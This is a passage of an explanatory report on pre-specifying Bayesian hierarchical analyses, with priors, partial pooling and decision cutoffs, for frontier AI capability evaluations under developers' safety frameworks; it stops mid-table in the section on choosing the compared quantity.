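# Bayesian hierarchical models as pre-specified analyses for AI capability evaluations

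## Capability evaluations, thresholds and Bayesian analysis

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do in some area, such as finding security flaws in software or guiding a novice through laboratory work. Developers of the most advanced systems use these tests to judge whether an AI model could help cause severe harm, and may delay a release or strengthen safeguards based on the results. Bayesian statistics represents uncertainty about an unknown quantity as a probability distribution and updates that distribution as data come in. In an evaluation, it gives the probability that the AI model's true success rate is above a critical level.

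That probability is most useful when attempts are few and expensive. It also depends on the evaluator's choices, such as which tasks to count and what to assume before testing. One proposal is therefore for evaluators to write down those choices before seeing any results, and to commit to acting once the probability passes a stated figure. They would use a hierarchical statistical model, which treats results on different tasks, difficulty levels and AI model versions as related, so that each result informs the estimates for the others.

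### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Evaluations differ a good deal in cost and realism. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three common designs. The simplest compares a new AI model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer considers safe. A "bottleneck" assessment tests for an ability, such as practical laboratory skill, that experts believe an attacker would have to acquire before causing serious harm. In a threat simulation, people work through much of an attack scenario, some with the AI model and some without, and the evaluator measures how much more often those with the model succeed.

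Evaluation results have consequences under safety frameworks, the policies in which developers say what they will do as their systems improve. These frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of performance or ability at which the developer has said it must act. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's framework attached required protections to each capability level, and the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before reaching the next level. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed eight with conditions for halting development.

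OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not deploy an AI model that reaches "High" until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and at "Critical" it also requires such safeguards during development. An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation.

In August 2026, OpenAI applied its Critical threshold for cybersecurity to an unreleased AI model named Astra. A model can meet this threshold by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security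 requirements. By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the threshold. The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) included a perfect score on one benchmark, far better results than its predecessor's on 20 recent flaws in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine), and expert-led tests in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with stronger protections, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

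OpenAI did not say in either of its first two announcements how many successes, on how many systems, would count as "many". That probably made little difference with the September evidence, but it mattered more in early August, when the company could say only that it could not rule out the level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework.

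Most frontier safety frameworks state their thresholds in words rather than numbers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, and eight developers scored 10% or less on the criterion for numerical risk thresholds. Developers typically referred to "meaningful uplift" without saying what counts as meaningful. The best numerical example they found was OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement: a generation's worth of progress in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

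Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also includes a number of this kind. The company treats its threshold for automated research as met if, among other conditions, it observes or expects AI capabilities to advance at double the baseline rate, meaning two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. If the baseline were a ninefold gain a year, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are still stated in words. The company also writes that it cannot yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will determine whether an AI model has passed a threshold, which makes it difficult to fix the whole analysis beforehand. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise describes using "holistic assessments" to determine whether the risk is acceptable.

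### Few trials, and a score near the line

Even if a developer stated a threshold as a success rate, τ, the evaluator would still have to estimate the AI model's true rate from a limited number of trials, where a trial is one attempt at one task. In agent evaluations, where an AI model uses tools over many steps, solving a single task can cost hundreds of dollars in computing charges, according to *HiBayES*, a page on which the UK government's AI Security Institute introduces its statistical framework for evaluations. In the paper that sets out the framework, also called *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) expect such costs to leave evaluators increasingly often with fewer than 20 or 30 data points per evaluation. In their own demonstration on GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, they ran each task ten times, citing cost.

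Good tasks are scarce as well. OpenAI built its set of 20 V8 flaws from those disclosed in the previous three months, because it worried that Astra's training data might have contaminated the older benchmark, and the supply of such recent flaws is limited. An evaluator who is short of tasks can repeat each one, but ten attempts at one task give less information than one attempt at each of ten tasks. In the GAIA results, some tasks were solved on every attempt and others on none. If every task were like that, 200 trials made up of ten attempts at each of 20 tasks would provide only 20 pieces of information about what the AI model can do.

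Luettgau and colleagues illustrate the resulting problem with a capability threshold of 25% correct answers on a benchmark. An AI model that scores 75% clearly exceeds it, but it is unclear whether a model that scores 24.9% is harmless and one that scores 25.1% is a risk, because the scores alone don't show how uncertain they are. In 1,000 trials, those two scores differ by only two successes (249 and 251), which could be luck, and at 200 dollars an attempt the experiment would cost 200,000 dollars. In 20 trials, neither score is possible, because each success changes the score by five percentage points.

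Capability estimates can fall close to a threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its acceleration was below the factor of two in its policy, though SiliconANGLE quoted it as "less confident in this assessment" than before. METR had access to the unredacted report, and according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated that the company's figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the AI models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

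### From a prior to a posterior

Bayesian analysis replaces a single score with a probability distribution. If an AI model succeeds in 7 of 10 trials, the distribution covers the possible values of its true success rate, *p*, which is the share it would get right over an endless run of similar trials. The calculation has three parts.

The prior is the probability distribution that the evaluator assigns to *p* before seeing the results. A uniform prior treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It is the beta distribution Beta(1, 1), where Beta(*a*, *b*) has a density proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1−*p*)^(*b*−1).

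The likelihood is the probability of the observed results for each possible value of *p*. If the trials are independent and share the same success rate, then for 7 successes and 3 failures it is proportional to *p*^7 × (1−*p*)^3. It peaks at *p* = 0.7 and is small when *p* is near 0 or 1.

Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives the posterior, which is the distribution of *p* given the data. With a beta prior, the evaluator can do this by adding the successes to *a* and the failures to *b*, so 7 successes and 3 failures turn Beta(1, 1) into Beta(8, 4). The posterior mean is 8/(8+4), or 0.67. This is a little under the raw score of 0.70 because the uniform prior has the same effect as one extra success and one extra failure.

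The posterior is wide after only ten trials, with a central 95% interval from about 0.39 to 0.89. With 70 successes in 100 trials, the posterior would be Beta(71, 31), and its central 95% interval would narrow to about 0.60 to 0.78.

Such a range is called a credible interval. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability, so someone who accepts the prior and the statistical model can say that *p* lies inside it with probability 0.95. The more familiar 95% confidence interval is computed by a method whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of many repetitions of the experiment. It does not give the probability that this particular AI model is above the threshold.

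With so few trials, the prior strongly affects the estimate. An evaluator who had watched an earlier AI model fail most of these tasks might start from Beta(2, 8), which has a mean of 0.20. The same 7 successes in 10 would give Beta(9, 11), with a mean of 0.45 instead of the 0.67 from a uniform prior. After 70 successes in 100, the means would be 0.65 and 0.70 respectively. Luettgau and colleagues think a uniform prior is often hard to defend, because evaluators usually know something about how hard the tasks are and how similar AI models have done. They answer the charge of subjectivity by arguing that a Bayesian analyst has to state the prior openly, which lets other researchers criticise it.

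### Why fix the analysis in advance

Stating a prior openly is of limited use if the evaluator picked it after seeing the results. The same is true of less conspicuous choices, such as which trials to exclude. Suppose the evaluator looks into the three failures in the example above and drops one because a software tool crashed. That leaves seven successes in nine trials, and the posterior mean is 0.73. If the evaluator instead looks into the successes and drops one because the AI model had seen the answer in training, six successes in nine give 0.64. Either exclusion is reasonable. The problem is checking only the failures or only the successes, since which ones an evaluator checks can easily depend on which result is unwelcome.

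Developers usually hope for a result below the threshold, because a result above it can mean delay and costly safeguards. They also face legal exposure, as Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. Such pressures can influence even an honest team. If it keeps refining its analysis until the answer looks right, it will tend to stop at the answer it hoped for.

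The dispute over Anthropic's acceleration shows how much these choices can matter. METR spent eleven weeks at the company, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the resulting figures. METR's main estimate was that scores on a capability index had been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under alternative analysis choices, the estimate itself ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included AI models from all developers. METR's baseline was progress between March 2024 and October 2025, which may not be the baseline that Anthropic's policy calls for. Still, with a threshold of 2, reasonable analysts could disagree about whether it had been crossed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the same report and thought it had.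 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Fixing an analysis in advance also has drawbacks. A plan for Astra that named the public benchmark would have committed OpenAI to a test on which the AI model scored 100% and whose contents it might already have seen. Anthropic had a milder version of this problem in 2024, when it replaced the autonomy tasks specified in its policy with others that it considered a stronger test. The change may well have been an improvement, but when a developer changes a test at the time of testing and explains why afterwards, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the change was an improvement or just convenient. A workable plan therefore needs a procedure for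 recording amendments with dates and reasons, and ideally a rule that evaluators make them before they see the results. Without such a plan, evaluators have to rely more on judgement. By February 2026 Anthropic was describing the assessments it needed to rule out one of its research thresholds as "more subjective than we would like".

### The proposal and how much of it exists

The full proposal combines a hierarchical model, a decision rule and a prior that outsiders can contest. The hierarchical model partially pools the results, estimating the success rate for each group of tasks partly from its own trials and partly from the other groups' trials. The decision rule requires action when the exceedance probability, the posterior probability that the success rate is above τ, reaches a cutoff, *c*. Evaluators write down the priors, the tasks, the grounds for excluding a trial and the value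 of *c* before testing, and outside reviewers can object while they can still be changed.

With the 25% threshold, a uniform prior and 1,000 trials, a score of 24.9% gives an exceedance probability of about 0.48, and a score of 25.1% gives about 0.54. A cautious developer that sets *c* at 0.10 would act in both cases, and one that requires 0.95 would act in neither. The rule still has a sharp cutoff, since with *c* at 0.5, probabilities of 0.499 and 0.501 lead to different decisions. Its advantage is that the developer has to state how much risk of a missed threshold it will tolerate.

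Several of these components are in public use. Luettgau and colleagues published the hierarchical model and its priors, recommended comparing credible intervals with thresholds, and called for probabilistic decision criteria. The UK AI Security Institute has released software for fitting such models. The published demonstrations used results from public benchmarks, and no release decision depended on them.

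Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's account of its Astra decision includes a binding rule that makes a release depend on a posterior probability and a cutoff chosen beforehand. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues reviewed could not support such a rule as written, because they give no numerical value for τ.

Even when a threshold is numerical, trials of existing AI models may not be enough to decide whether it has been met. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met its acceleration threshold. Zinner quotes the company as having based this on what it expected from future AI models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A posterior computed from trials of existing models could inform such a judgement, but the developer would also need a forecast, and would have to state and defend the forecast's assumptions.

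## How a hierarchical model pools tasks, difficulty levels and model versions

The earlier calculation, with 7 successes in 10 trials, assumed the same success rate for all ten attempts. Most evaluations cover several task families, which are groups of similar tasks such as web exploitation or cryptography, and an AI model may be much better at one than at another. A hierarchical model estimates how much success rates differ between families, and this determines how much the results in one family influence the estimates for the others.

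### The equations

Suppose that an AI model attempts *n*ⱼ trials in task family *j* and succeeds in *y*ⱼ of them. The simplest hierarchical model has four lines, in which "~" means "follows the distribution":

- *y*ⱼ ~ Binomial(*n*ⱼ, *p*ⱼ)
- logit(*p*ⱼ) = *θ*ⱼ
- *θ*ⱼ ~ Normal(*μ*, *σ*²)
- *μ* ~ Normal(*m*, *s*²) and *σ* ~ HalfNormal(*h*)

The binomial line applies the same likelihood as before to each family separately, with *p*ⱼ as the family's true success rate. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, log(*p*/(1−*p*)). It turns a success rate of 0.2 into −1.39, 0.5 into 0 and 0.7 into 0.85. Statisticians use it because a normal distribution has no limits, so applying one directly to success rates would give some probability to values below 0 or above 1.

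The line for *θ*ⱼ connects the families through the assumption that their logits come from one normal distribution with centre *μ* and spread *σ*. The evaluator knows neither *μ* nor *σ*, so each needs a prior. The half-normal prior on *σ* is the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero, so it allows only positive spreads and makes small ones more probable than large ones. The evaluator chooses *m*, *s* and *h* before testing.

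Because no simple formula gives the posterior for all these quantities together, software draws thousands of sets of values in proportion to their posterior probability, using a technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo. By default, Luettgau and colleagues run four chains of draws, discard the first 2,000 as a warm-up and keep 2,000 to 4,000. The exceedance probability for family *j* is the share of the kept draws in which *p*ⱼ is above τ.

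The common distribution rests on exchangeability, the assumption that before seeing the results the evaluator knows nothing that distinguishes one family from another. The families can still have very different success rates, as long as shuffling their labels would not change what the evaluator expects before seeing the results. An evaluator who already knows that one family consists of much harder tasks has to include that knowledge in the model.

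Medical statisticians use the same equations in basket trials, which test one drug on several groups of patients, called baskets, who share a genetic change but have different diseases. Baskets are often small. *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* (Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of the cancer drug vemurafenib in which each basket was meant to have 13 patients, but the thyroid cancer basket had only seven. An evaluator with ten trials per task family has similarly little data on each family.

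### No pooling, complete pooling and partial pooling

The spread, *σ*, controls how much each family's estimate depends on data from the other families. When *σ* is close to zero, all families have nearly the same success rate, so the evaluator may as well combine all the trials and estimate one rate, which is called complete pooling. When *σ* is very large, one family's rate gives almost no information about another's, so there is no pooling and each estimate is based on that family's own trials. Values of *σ* between these extremes give partial pooling.

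On the logit scale, the partially pooled estimate for a family is approximately a weighted average, *w* × (the family's own result) + (1−*w*) × *μ*, with *w* = *σ*²/(*σ*² + *v*). The variance of the family's own result, *v*, is about 1/(*np*(1−*p*)) for *n* trials and success rate *p*. With *σ* at 1 and *p* near 0.2, *w* is about 0.62 for a family with 10 trials and about 0.94 for one with 100. This movement towards the common centre *μ* is called shrinkage, and it is greatest for families with fewer trials.

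Suppose an AI model makes ten attempts in each of five task families and succeeds 1, 0, 2, 1 and 7 times. A beta distribution makes the arithmetic easier than a normal one. Assume for now that the evaluator already knows the families' shared distribution of success rates is Beta(1.6, 6.4). Its mean is 1.6/8, or 0.2, and it counts as much as 8 trials.

| Task family | Successes in 10 trials | No pooling | Partial pooling | Complete pooling |
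|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| B | 0 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| C | 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| D | 1 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| E | 7 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The figures are posterior means. Without pooling, each family's rate has its own uniform prior. With complete pooling, all families share a single rate, which also has a uniform prior. For family E, partial pooling updates Beta(1.6, 6.4) to Beta(8.6, 9.4), which has a mean of 8.6/18, or about 0.48. This mean weights the raw score of 0.70 by 10/18 and the common mean of 0.20 by 8/18.

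If the capability threshold is a success rate of 0.5, the exceedance probability for family E is 0.89 without pooling, 0.42 with partial pooling and about 3 in 100,000 with complete pooling. The same seven successes can therefore suggest that a breach of the threshold is probable, uncertain or extremely unlikely, depending on the pooling.

### Estimating the spread

In practice the evaluator does not know the common distribution, so a full hierarchical model estimates its spread from the same results. In a small version of this calculation, the evaluator keeps the mean at 0.2 but allows three possible distributions: a wide one worth 2 trials, the earlier one worth 8, and a narrow one worth 32. The evaluator gives each a prior probability of one third, multiplies that by the probability of the observed results under that distribution, and rescales the three products to sum to 1.

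| Common distribution | Probability after families A to D | Probability after all five | Estimate for family E | Probability that E exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, Beta(0.4, 1.6) | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Medium, Beta(1.6, 6.4) | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Narrow, Beta(6.4, 25.6) | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The four weak families have similar results, which makes the wide distribution less probable. Family E's seven successes would be very unlikely under the narrow distribution, so adding that family cuts the narrow distribution's probability from 0.41 to 0.10. Averaged over the three distributions, the estimate for family E is 0.52 and its exceedance probability is 0.55, up from 0.48 and 0.42 when the spread was fixed. Family E's result weakens the pull on its own estimate and also on the other four, because all five families share one spread.

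### Adding task difficulty

Easy and hard tasks often sit in the same family, and an evaluator who ignores this may mistake a change in the mix of tasks for a change in ability. The simplest remedy is to add difficulty to the equation as a covariate (a known characteristic of each task), as in logit(*p*) = *θ*ⱼ − *β* × difficulty. If *β* is 1.5 per level, an AI model that solves 80% of level-1 tasks would solve 47% at level 2 and 17% at level 3. If the steps between levels are equal, results on easy tasks that are cheap to run then help to estimate the success rate on hard, expensive ones. Exchangeability is also easier to defend, since it need only hold for the differences that remain after accounting for difficulty.

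Luettgau and colleagues gave each of the three levels of the GAIA benchmark its own term, drawn from a common distribution, instead of assuming equal steps between levels. Their equations do not include the order of the levels, so the prior does not make level 3 harder than level 2.

Two tasks with the same label can still differ. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, gives every task its own difficulty. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, use a version in which an AI model with ability *θ* solves task *i* with probability

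*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*ᵢ(*θ* − *b*ᵢ))).

Here *b*ᵢ is the task's difficulty and *a*ᵢ is its discrimination, which is how sharply the success rate rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the AI model succeeds half the time. When ability is one unit above difficulty, it succeeds 73% of the time if the discrimination is 1 and 88% of the time if it is 2. A task with a discrimination near zero gives almost no information about ability. Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, so the scale has no natural zero.

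The evaluator estimates all these quantities from a table of which AI models solved which tasks. This works poorly for very easy or very hard tasks. Liu and colleagues excluded cybersecurity challenges that no AI model had solved, because the difficulty estimates for those challenges would have been unreliable. This is a problem for capability thresholds, since the tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability are often ones that no earlier AI model could do. The results show that such tasks are hard, but the estimate of how hard they are depends largely on the prior.

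How long a task takes people is an outside measure of its difficulty. Liu and colleagues used METR's data on how long each of 170 software tasks would take someone with the relevant knowledge but no familiarity with the particular task. Estimated difficulty rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of that time (*R*² = 0.81). Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as long, so a tenfold increase in time is about 2.8 units. An AI model that solves half of all one-hour tasks would solve about 6% of ten-hour tasks if the discrimination is 1, and about 20% if it is 0.5.

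Using human completion time to measure difficulty assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI models. It also assumes that each doubling of time adds the same amount of difficulty, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen, and that the relationship holds in subjects outside the calibration data. The strong fit comes from tasks that range from single computer operations to research engineering, and such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to find.

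Other human measures of difficulty have done worse. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) estimated question difficulties from the results of 22 AI models. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, these estimates were only weakly related to the labels that question writers had assigned on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond. People and AI models may find different questions hard, or the labels may have measured difficulty poorly even for people.

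Item response theory in this form also gives each AI model a single ability. In a funding proposal on Manifund, Laurence Aitchison and Desi Ivanova argue that most benchmarks require several. A mathematical word problem, for example, requires a model both to understand the text and to do the arithmetic. They proposed inferring separate capabilities from which questions models get right and wrong. This would suit dangerous skills better than a single number, but it needs much more data, and Neel Nanda, one of the funders, listed the cost of data among his main concerns.

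### Adding earlier versions of the AI model

Evaluators have often tested a new AI model's predecessors on some of the same tasks. The simplest way to use those results is to treat the versions as exchangeable, with abilities drawn from one normal distribution. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) does this with the 54 AI models in its leaderboard data. This is reasonable for measuring how well a leaderboard ranks AI models of that kind.

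A more detailed structure nests versions within developers. Each version's ability varies around its developer's average, and the developers' averages vary around an overall average, with a separate spread at each level. The estimate for a new version therefore draws mostly on data from the same developer's other versions. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that evaluators might one day use similarities between related versions to predict an AI model's capabilities before testing it.

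Neither structure accounts for the order of the versions, although developers release new ones because they expect them to be better. Suppose four earlier versions had logits of −2.0, −1.5, −1.0 and −0.5, or success rates from 12% to 38%. Their mean is −1.25 and their variance is about 0.42. A fifth version continues the progression, with a true success rate of 50% (a logit of 0), and succeeds in 10 of 20 trials. The sampling variance of its logit is 0.2, so *w* is 0.42/(0.42 + 0.2), or about 0.68. The pooled estimate is 0.68 × 0 + 0.32 × (−1.25), or −0.40, which is a success rate of 40%.

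This error is systematic. If *θ* is the new version's true ability, the estimate is off by (1−*w*)(*μ*−*θ*) on average, which is negative whenever the new version is better than the average of the old ones. More trials reduce the error. With 40 successes in 80, for example, the estimate would be 47%. A full hierarchical model would also update the common centre and spread with the new results, which reduces the bias but does not remove it.

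An ordered trend deals with the problem more directly. It sets *θ* = *α* + *β* × (release date) + a random deviation, so the new version's estimate shrinks towards the trend's prediction. In the example, the prediction and the estimate are both 50%. The adjustment can be large. Liu and colleagues estimated that the length of tasks AI models could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every six months. On their scale, ability therefore rises by about 0.85 units every six months, enough to raise the success rate on a task with a discrimination of 1 from 30% to 50%.

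If progress suddenly accelerates, an estimate based on a trend will again be too low, and evaluators may be most anxious to detect such a jump. The spread of the random deviation determines how easily the estimate can depart from the trend, so it belongs in the plan along with the trend itself. Evaluators can also give older results less weight, as described in a later section.

A correct overall trend may still miss changes on particular tasks. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *HSPR* that a new software agent can have different outcomes on tasks where earlier agents had identical results. Their method therefore treats the success rate of each group of tasks as uncertain and updates it as the new agent's results arrive. Pooling also needs some overlap in the tasks the AI models attempted. Without it, hierarchical priors will still produce an estimate, but Hardy and colleagues warn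 that the priors cannot supply the missing evidence.

### When pooling hides a dangerous skill

Capability thresholds often concern one skill. An AI model that fails at four kinds of cyberattack may still be dangerous if it is good at a fifth. In the worked example, partial pooling with a fixed distribution reduced the exceedance probability for the strong family from 0.89 to 0.42, which could easily change a decision. Daniells and colleagues describe the same problem in basket trials, where pooling can pull the estimate for an unusual basket away from its true value. Drug researchers worry mainly that results from other baskets will make an ineffective treatment look better, but for a dangerous capability, it is usually more serious to underestimate a strong result because the others are weak.

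However, an evaluator who looks for the highest of many raw scores will raise many false alarms, and shrinkage corrects for this. If true success rates vary as Beta(1.6, 6.4), for example, about 2% of families will score at least 7 out of 10. An evaluation with 50 families would then have a 63% chance of producing at least one such score, and only about half of the families that score this high would have a true rate above 0.5.

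*Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) returns to a well-known set of 1970 batting averages for 18 baseball players. Shrinkage lowered the prediction for one exceptional player too far, but it was right to lower the predictions for others. Roberto Clemente had hits in 40% of his first 45 at-bats. Shrinkage towards the group's average of 26.5% gave a prediction of 29.0% for the rest of the season, but he achieved 34.6%. The next three players fell from 37.8%, 35.6% and 33.3% to 29.8%, 27.6% and 22.2%. Nothing in the early averages alone set Clemente apart from the player just below him.

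Efron and Morris proposed "limited translation" estimators, which cap how far shrinkage can move any one estimate and give up only a little of the overall gain in accuracy. Pericchi and Perez obtain a similar effect by replacing the normal distribution with a heavy-tailed one, which gives more probability to extreme cases. With a normal distribution, the pull on a group is its distance from the centre, *d*, divided by *σ*², so it keeps growing with distance. With a Cauchy distribution of scale *σ*, the pull is 2*d*/(*σ*² + *d*²), which peaks at a distance of *σ* and then fades. At a distance of 3*σ*, the normal pull is five times the Cauchy pull. Pericchi and Perez's 80% prediction intervals for Clemente included his later average when they used heavy tails, but not when they used the conventional priors.

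A mixture model explicitly allows for exceptions. In *Robust exchangeability designs for early phase clinical trials with multiple strata*, Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2015) proposed a design in which each group belongs to the common distribution with some prior probability and otherwise has its own prior. For family E, we assume even prior odds of belonging, a common distribution of Beta(1.6, 6.4) and a uniform prior as the alternative. Seven successes in ten have a probability of 1.3% under the common distribution and 9.1% under the uniform prior, so the posterior probability that family E does not belong to the common distribution is 9.1/(9.1 + 1.3), or about 0.87. Its estimate rises to 0.64 and its exceedance probability to 0.83. The other four families each have a posterior probability of about 0.7 of belonging to the common distribution.

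Moderate exceptions are harder to recognise. Four successes in ten are equally probable under both priors, so a family with that score would stay at even odds and continue to borrow. Daniells and colleagues criticise the usual practice of fixing the starting odds at even because it leaves borrowing from an unlike group too probable. Their modification sets the odds from the measured similarity of the groups' results. They also tested a method that sets the spread from a statistical test of whether all groups are alike, but under its standard settings one unusual group can stop the sharing among all groups. A later section covers how often these methods reach wrong conclusions.

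Evaluators can also report each family separately, with its raw count and its estimates with and without pooling. Readers would then see both 0.89 and 0.42 for family E and could ask why they differ. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), for example, fitted its five laboratory tasks both independently and with partial pooling. Evaluators would still have to specify in advance which figure should trigger action. They could also keep a particularly dangerous skill out of the pool altogether. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, similarly treat broad domains such as law and coding as independent and pool only the subdomains within each one, such as coding in Python and in C++.

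### Why the prior on the spread matters with few groups

Fifty trials spread across five families provide only five pieces of information about how much the families differ, so the prior on *σ* can determine much of the shrinkage. In the calculation with three candidate distributions, if the evaluator had given the wide, medium and narrow ones prior probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 instead of one third each, the exceedance probability for family E would have been 0.39. With those prior probabilities reversed, it would have been 0.66. With 20 families, made up of four copies of the same results, the two priors would give 0.53 and 0.69, so the choice of prior would still matter, but less.

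Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, examined the problem using data on test-coaching programmes in eight schools. A uniform prior on *σ* worked well with all eight schools. With only three, the posterior included implausibly large values of *σ*, which would have led to too little shrinkage. Gelman therefore used a half-Cauchy prior, which makes very large values less probable without ruling them out. He recommended this kind of prior when there are fewer than about five groups. With one or two groups, the uniform prior does not produce a valid posterior.

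Priors that appear neutral can mislead. Analysts had often chosen inverse-gamma priors for the spread between groups because they seemed to contain little information, but Gelman warned against them. Even with data from eight schools, these priors concentrated the posterior for the spread near zero and increased shrinkage. Data from a few groups cannot rule out a spread of zero, so a prior that peaks there can strongly influence the posterior.

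The same concern applies to the published equations for AI evaluations. To compare an AI model's coding with its reasoning, Luettgau and colleagues gave the spread between domains a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 on the logit scale. With 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, the prior had little effect, and the estimates of 47% and 84% stayed close to the raw averages. With five families of ten trials each, the same prior would pull family E's estimate from 0.70 down to about 0.25. This prior would therefore decide the result of a small evaluation, although Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe the priors in Luettgau and colleagues' framework as non-informative.

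A 2018 post on Andrew Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, later favoured a half-normal prior with a scale of 1. If the central success rate is 20%, a spread of 1 places about two thirds of task families between 8% and 40%, while a spread of 0.1 places them between 18% and 22%. An evaluator who would not be very surprised to find one family at 70% can reject the narrower prior before running any trials.

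## Deciding from the probability that a threshold is exceeded

Under the proposed rule, the developer acts when the posterior exceedance probability reaches the decision cutoff, *c*. In the five-family example, the strong family had an exceedance probability of 0.42 with partial pooling, so a developer would act with a cutoff of 0.1 but not with a cutoff of 0.5.

### Deriving the cutoff from the costs of errors

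The developer can make two mistakes. A false alarm means acting when the true success rate is below τ, at a cost *F*. A missed capability means not acting when the rate is above τ, at a cost *M*. If the exceedance probability is *q*, then acting has an expected cost of (1−*q*) × *F* and not acting has an expected cost of *q* × *M*. Acting is cheaper when *q* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*), so

*c* = *F* / (*F* + *M*).

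If a missed capability is nine times as bad as a false alarm, *c* is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. If the two are equally bad, *c* is 0.5. Only the ratio matters, so choosing *c* doesn't require an absolute measure of how bad a catastrophe would be. The ratio can also be calculated from *c*. A developer that waits for a probability of 0.95 before acting is implicitly treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a missed capability.

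This is standard decision theory. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) applies the same algebra to manufacturing, where engineers must decide from a limited sample whether a production process meets its specification. They accept the process only if the posterior probability that it falls short is at or below a limit that depends on the costs of false acceptance and false rejection.

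The costs are harder to state for AI. A developer knows roughly what a needless delay would cost it, but most of the cost of a missed capability would fall on other people. That cost depends on how likely harm is to follow, and reasonable people could easily disagree about that probability by a factor of ten. Suppose a delay costs $50 million and an attack would cause $10 billion of damage. If releasing the AI model without extra safeguards adds a 1% chance of such an attack, *M* is $100 million and *c* is 0.33. If it adds a 10% chance, *M* is $1 billion and *c* is about 0.05.

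*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), argues that defining an intolerable risk is a problem for society, not for statistics. People exposed to AI-enabled cyberattacks mostly did not choose the risk, and those who control it do not suffer from it. This is a good reason for a regulator or legislature to set the ratio, or at least a maximum for *c*, with developers supplying evidence about the cost of delay. If the developer sets both costs, outsiders should at least be able to see them before testing starts.

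### Choosing the quantity before the test

An exceedance probability is the probability that a chosen quantity exceeds the capability threshold τ, and an evaluation has several quantities to choose from. Suppose an AI model makes ten attempts in each of three task families and succeeds 3, 4 and 5 times. For simplicity, assume the evaluator already knows that success rates in such families follow a Beta(2, 3) distribution, which has a mean of 0.4. The threshold τ is 0.5.

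| Quantity compared with the threshold | Exceedance probability |
|---|---|
| Average rate over the three tested families | 0.08 |
| Rate in a new family of the same kind | 0.31 |
| Rate in the third family (5 successes in 10) | 0.40 |
| Highest true rate in any of the three families | 0.57 |

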